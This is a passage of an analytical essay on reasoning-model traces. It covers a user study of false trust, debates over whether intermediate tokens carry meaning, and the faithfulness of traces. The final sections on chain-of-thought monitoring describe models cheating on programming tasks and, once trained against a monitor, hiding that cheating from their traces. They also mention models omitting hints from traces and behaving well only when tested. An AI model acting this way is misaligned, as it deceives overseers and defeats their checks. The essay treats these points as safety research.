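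Each person saw eight problems with R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the others at random. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment. The study had five groups, with 25 people planned for each:

- One group saw only the answer.
- One also saw R1's full trace.
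- One saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini.
- One saw a one-sided explanation by another model, DeepSeek V3, which had instructions to explain why the answer was correct even when it was wrong.
- One saw arguments by DeepSeek V3 both for and against the answer.

The researchers compare the arguments for and against an answer to peer review, in which reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else decides. In their example, R1 evaluated an integral correctly. The argument against its answer listed mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but none that R1 had made.

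Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

False trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

The table shows the results in percent.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| R1's trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
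| One-sided explanation | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 |

For example, the people who saw R1's traces accepted 75 of 100 right answers and 54 of 100 wrong ones, so their false trust was 54 / (75 + 54) = 41.9%. The people who saw only the answer accepted 58 of 96 right answers and 52 of 96 wrong ones, which gives 52 / 110 = 47.3%. (The percentages imply that this group and the one with arguments for and against had 24 people, not 25.)

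Because half the answers were wrong, someone who accepted answers at random would average about 50% false trust, and the people who saw only the answer did little better. The researchers chose this error rate because a nearly perfect AI would give people few wrong answers to trust. With a more accurate AI, all the false-trust figures would be much lower. If one answer in ten were wrong and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, false trust would be about 9% with the answer alone and 7% with the trace.

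### Did traces increase false trust?

In their position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues cite this study as evidence that traces and summaries substantially increase false trust. They add that people are more likely to accept a wrong answer when they see a trace or summary with it than when they see the answer alone.

The results don't support this. People accepted 54.0% of wrong answers with the trace and 54.2% without it, and the trace raised their acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 percentage points. By the study's formula, the group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust. The position paper's advice to verify answers may still be good, but it needs other evidence.

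The study's text also doesn't match its tables. Palod and colleagues, who call traces "persuasive but not informative", write that only arguments for and against brought false trust below its level with the answer alone, but in the tables all four formats did. They also write that only arguments for and against led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but summaries also did both.

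In a footnote, the researchers suggest that false trust was highest when people saw only the answer because those with limited knowledge couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones without more information. That is plausible, but it undermines their conclusion, because if people judged better after seeing a trace, the trace must have told them something useful.

The results for problems that people said they could not solve are especially hard to reconcile with Kambhampati's critique, because this is the situation that worries him most. On those problems, people judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the trace and 46.7% with the answer alone. Their false trust was 43.9% with the trace, the lowest of any format, and 54.3% with the answer alone.

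A trace can help people judge an answer even if it isn't faithful, because a reader who finds an algebra mistake in it has a reason to doubt the answer.

Still, the study is too small to settle the matter. Its significance tests compare each group only with the group that saw arguments for and against, so they don't compare the trace with the answer alone. A rough calculation from the counts, treating every judgment as independent, gives a 95% range of about 2 to 28 points for the trace's effect on accepting right answers. For wrong answers, the range runs from a 14-point decrease to a 14-point increase, so traces could lead people to accept substantially more wrong answers without this study detecting it.

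The one-sided explanation fits the researchers' conclusion better. It raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high as with arguments for and against (p = 0.017). People said it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace, even though a different model had written the explanation afterwards. But acceptance of wrong answers was only about four points higher than with the answer alone, which could easily be chance. The result is also weak evidence about traces, which the position paper mainly criticizes.

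Showing people arguments for and against an answer looks promising. People who saw them judged 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 53.1% for people who saw only the answer. Both groups accepted 57.3% of answers, so the improvement came from choosing better which ones to accept. The main statistical test gives p = 0.032 for this difference, but a simpler comparison in the same appendix gives a range from −2.6 to +17.0 points, which includes zero. The paper mentions no correction for running 15 such tests.

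People who saw the trace were just as accurate overall as people who saw arguments for and against the answer, at 60.5%. But they accepted more wrong answers, while people who saw the arguments rejected more right ones. Arguments for and against are therefore the better choice when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

The helpfulness ratings are the study's best evidence for Kambhampati's worry. People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached it, and only 35.6% of the time when they said it hadn't. But these ratings were a poor guide to whether the answer was right. The published percentages imply that people called the trace helpful for 62 of the 100 right answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones. People rated the trace after judging the answer, though, so some may have called it helpful because they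 had already accepted its conclusion.

### Other studies of readers

Independent studies support the worry about explanations in general more than the specific claim about traces. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which Palod and colleagues cite, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general knowledge questions. People relied less on wrong answers when sources were shown or when the explanations contained inconsistencies. But Kim and colleagues did not test the long traces of reasoning models.

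Palod and colleagues also cite *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), in which Bo and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from relying too much on a language model's advice. These methods reduced over-reliance but didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the model. That result is a reason to repeat the test of arguments for and against an answer with more people before recommending such arguments.

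*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) looked at whether people notice errors in a model's written reasoning. Trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the model's output, even when the reasoning was flawed. People also tended to accept reasoning with missing steps because they assumed the steps were too obvious to mention. A trace can't help people who read it this way catch a wrong answer. Palod's participants may have read more carefully than most users do, since they earned money for each correct judgment.

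## What do intermediate tokens do, and can they serve as evidence about a model?

If a trace is not an account of how the model reached its answer, writing one must improve the answer for some other reason. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) look for that reason in the model's training, and describe training with a verifier as gradually "compiling reasoning into retrieval".

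In long multiplication, for example, a model that is reliable with three-digit numbers will sometimes get a four-digit problem right. The verifier identifies those successes, and training makes similar outputs more likely. Once the model is reliable with four digits, it starts to get some five-digit problems right, and the process repeats. If it never gets a harder problem right, training has nothing to reinforce. On this view, the model gets better, up to some limit, at producing text that ends in the right number, but it may never learn a multiplication procedure that works at any length.

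The tokens themselves, according to Kambhampati and colleagues, work as an addition to the prompt. For a task T and some added text PA ("prompt augmentation"), they write:

Pr(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > Pr(Sol(LLM(T), T))

LLM(x) is what the model writes after the input x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves T. The inequality means that the model is more likely to solve the task if it gets the extra text first. People used to supply this text by hand, with worked examples or the phrase "let's think step by step". A reasoning model learns to write its own, and the best text may depend on both the task and the model. The text doesn't have to make sense to a person for the inequality to hold. The researchers point out that gibberish can also change a model's behavior, as people trying to get around safety training have found.

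But the inequality is true of any text that helps, including a sound derivation. For example, "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68" makes the answer 408 more likely, perhaps because the model adds the two numbers. The inequality shows that a trace helps but not why, so we can't use it to choose between Kambhampati's view and the ordinary one. In the 2026 position paper, he and his colleagues call the idea speculative.

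In a July 2026 interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati compared intermediate tokens to words that people mumble to jog their memory, where the exact words hardly matter as long as they bring up something useful. He placed approximate retrieval between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. He also said it made no sense to him that a model would describe its steps before giving the solution, because describing the steps is much harder than guessing the solution.

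### Dots instead of words

The clearest evidence that tokens can help without meaning anything comes from Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. They gave a small model a list of two-digit pairs and asked whether it contained three pairs whose first digits and second digits each add up to a number ending in 0. In the list 05, 75, 22 and 13, the last three pairs qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. On long lists, the model failed when it had to answer immediately but reached 100% accuracy when it could write a row of dots first.

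The dots help because the model runs a computation at every token, whatever the token is. At each dot it can add one pair of items and look for a third that completes the sum. At the final token, it can then use the results from all the dots.

Dots help only with calculations that can run side by side. Each calculation has to fit within the model's fixed number of layers, because a dot, unlike a written result, can't carry a result back to the first layer for another round. Pfau and colleagues therefore expect that dots can't replace words on problems that need a long sequence of dependent steps. Their model also had to learn from examples that split the problem into parallel parts, because training on more natural step-by-step solutions didn't teach it to use the dots.

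Such filler didn't help commercial models of the time, but it does help some newer ones. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a set of 907 fairly easy competition math problems and made it answer immediately. It solved 45% of them, and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were inserted after the question. Dots or dummy Latin text worked about as well. But on a set of arithmetic problems, filler cut the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 53% to 32%.

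With an ordinary trace, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems. Filler improved its score about an eighth as much as a real trace did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the words hardly matter. The result also weakens Kambhampati's argument that describing the steps is harder than guessing the answer, because on nearly half of these problems the model couldn't guess the answer but could reach it by writing a trace.

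### Vectors instead of words

Each computation in a language model produces a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The model normally converts this vector into a single token and takes that token as its next input. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues skipped the token and fed the vector straight back in, a method they call Coconut. They started with a small model, GPT-2, that wrote out its steps, and replaced the steps with vectors one at a time during training. The position paper cites Coconut as a sign that models may do better once developers stop requiring the intermediate steps to be in language.

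The results were mixed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on grade-school math and on ProsQA, a logic test in which the model must find a path through linked statements such as "every A is a B".

| | Math | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Written steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Vectors | 34.1 | 97.0 |

Hao and colleagues think a vector can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model needn't commit to one path too early. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) cast doubt on this in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* They cut the vectors short and found that the models often gave the same answer on logic tests with no vectors at all. The gain on ProsQA may come from the training schedule.

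On math, the vectors mattered more and were fairly readable. In Coconut and a similar system, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could recover the expected calculations from the vectors for 71–93% of right answers, but only 24–36% of wrong ones. The models kept to familiar calculations without the words, though this isn't surprising, since they had learned from written steps.

### Did readable traces make R1 worse?

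Kambhampati and colleagues also point to R1-Zero and its mixed-language traces. They write that its accuracy fell when DeepSeek retrained it on curated English traces. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives scores for each stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | After fine-tuning on readable traces | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (math) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
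| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 65.9 |

Accuracy on math and science fell at first, which DeepSeek blames on the small number of curated examples. After further training, the final R1 beat R1-Zero on AIME and on all the coding tests but stayed behind on CNMO and GPQA. So many things changed between the two models that the comparison can't isolate the effect of readability. DeepSeek separately tested one part of readability, a reward for keeping the trace in one language, and reports a slight loss of performance, so making traces readable seems to lower performance a little.

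### Can retrieval solve an open problem?

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, rejects Kambhampati's view entirely. He told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would" while discussing the famous unit distance problem, which an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. The problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bubeck said the model solved it without proof-checking software.

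He added that OpenAI had released the model's chain of thought for anyone to look at. But according to Quanta, OpenAI released a "rewritten summary" that two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model. The summary may be accurate, but without the raw trace, outsiders can't tell what the original looked like, let alone whether the model depended on it.

The proof itself is more of a problem for Kambhampati, because a model can't retrieve the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. He can reply that retrieval is approximate, and that a model combines pieces of known arguments. But much of human mathematics also combines known techniques in new ways. If that counts as approximate retrieval too, the term no longer distinguishes what models do from what people call reasoning. The hypothesis has content only if it predicts failures, for example on longer problems or unfamiliar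 wording, and the planning results show that newer models have overcome many failures of that kind. In the 2025 essay, Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that it was still unsettled whether reasoning models had moved beyond retrieval.

Bubeck also dismissed Apple's well-known finding that reasoning models collapsed on larger puzzles, attributing it to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. *The rise of reasoning machines* objects more generally to claims that models can't reason, arguing that individual failures can't prove the absence of an ability. Both objections are fair, and the researchers Quanta interviewed agreed that findings on small open models may not carry over to the latest ones. But the objections concern what models can solve, not what we can learn from their traces.

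### What changes after an "aha"?

DeepSeek's example of an "aha moment" comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The model is partway through solving an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and calls this an aha moment. It then starts again from the original equation and squares both sides, as it did the first time. The published excerpt ends there, so readers can't tell whether the second attempt went on to differ from the first.

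Kambhampati objects that nothing changes at such a point except that the context is one token longer. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this. A language model has no private memory that lasts from one token to the next. It stores earlier internal results to save time, but it could recompute all of them from the text. So an insight can't build up independently of the text.

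The one-token argument doesn't settle whether "wait" marks anything. Suppose the model writes "17 × 4 = 78" and then "wait". If "wait" is more likely after 78 than after the correct 68, the model's computation at that point must have responded to the error. The computation for later tokens can use the results of that earlier computation directly, as well as the word itself. The model may therefore have registered the mistake before writing "wait", and this may affect what it writes next. Or "wait" may be a habit that training happened to reward. To find out, researchers would have to look inside the model or remove the word and see what changes.

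Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who may add one word to a whiteboard before each wipe. The person would write down whatever they need for the next round, which is not the same as an explanation. The paper's example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones, so a program needs the whole list before 42 to calculate it. But the list doesn't reveal the rule, which gives 42 as 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. The program could also add ten to every number it writes and subtract it again when reading, so an observer would misread even the numbers.

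In this account, the tokens play a larger role than they would as mumbling, because changing what is on the board changes the rest of the work. The account also explains how a trace can be useful and still be a poor explanation. Levy and colleagues allow that models may tend to use words in their ordinary sense because they learned from so much human text, but how far they do so is an empirical question.

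### Faithfulness in large models

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether traces leave things out by giving models questions with hints about the answer. Models often switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their traces, so a reader would have missed the main reason for the answer. The test shows that a trace can be incomplete, but it doesn't show that the steps in the trace had no effect.

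*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) tests how individual sentences in a reasoning trace affect the final answer. The researchers had a model rewrite single sentences and continue from there, then measured how often the answer changed. Some sentences had a large effect, especially ones that set out a plan or went back on an earlier step. That result is difficult to reconcile with the view that the trace has no effect on the answer.

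Quanta Magazine cites contrary evidence from a 2025 study by Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley. When large open models answered math questions, 30–60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answer, and removing half of them barely hurt performance. This is good evidence that traces contain a lot of padding. But a step can be faithful even if the model doesn't need it. If a model works out 17 × 24 three times and gets 408 each time, deleting any one of the calculations won't change the answer.

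Traces in large models contain some information about how the model reached its answer, but not all of it, and a reader usually can't tell which sentences the answer depended on. Training may not improve this. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, told Quanta he doubted that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful traces.

### Should anyone monitor traces?

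The disagreement matters most for safety. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and many other researchers from AI companies and elsewhere argue that developers should read traces, or have other models read them, for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They accept that this monitoring will miss some misbehavior. They also call it fragile, because traces could become uninformative if training methods change or models reason in vectors instead of words, and they urge developers to preserve it while they can.

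Part of their case is that when a task needs a long series of dependent steps, the intermediate results have to pass through the tokens. This fits the theory behind the dot experiments and suggests that traces are most informative when the task is hard for the model. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) supports this. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, caught more cheating on programming tasks by reading a model's traces than by looking only at its actions. But when they trained the model against the monitor, it learned to cheat without revealing it in its traces.

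Kambhampati and colleagues think it unwise to depend on traces for safety until there is more than circumstantial evidence that the tokens correspond to internal computations. They also take descriptions of this connection as "fragile" and in need of protection as an admission that monitoring may be an illusion. *On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces*, a blog post that builds on their paper, extends the criticism to research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. It argues that studies may claim too much when traces are their main evidence of deception.

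That is a reasonable warning about any study that has only the trace to go on, but it sets too high a standard for monitoring. A monitor can work without a faithful account of the computation if the trace predicts bad behavior better than the actions alone do, and Baker and colleagues showed that it sometimes does. A signal can also be "fragile" without being "illusory". The critique does establish that the two possible results of monitoring deserve different weight. A trace that describes a plan to cheat is a good reason to investigate, but an innocent-looking trace is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

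### Verifying the answer instead

Kambhampati proposes that users ignore the trace and check the answer instead, either themselves or with the help of a third party, ideally a program built for that kind of problem. Where such a program exists, this is clearly better, because once a plan or proof has been confirmed, it no longer matters what the model wrote on the way.

Many questions have no such checker. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust these systems even in fields where they can't verify the results. Kambhampati's theory adds to this concern, because if models owe their reliability to verifiers used in training, they should be least reliable where no verifier exists. *DeepSeek-R1* mentions the same difficulty for tasks such as writing, where DeepSeek kept reinforcement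 learning short because it had no dependable way to score the results.

Checking answers also does little to address the concern behind monitoring, which is that a model may behave well whenever it is tested, and so pass every check, but behave badly the rest of the time. For models that act through other software, Kambhampati and colleagues describe a version of their generate-and-check approach that inspects the model's tool calls as it works, so that a verifier can step in before the final result. This catches bad actions that someone has defined in advance, but it won't reveal a harmful plan whose steps each look harmless. The trace might still help a monitor in that case.

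For questions without a checker, a written argument that a person can verify step by step may be the most useful thing a model can provide. The argument has to be valid and readable, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Training that rewards only the final answer doesn't ensure validity or readability.
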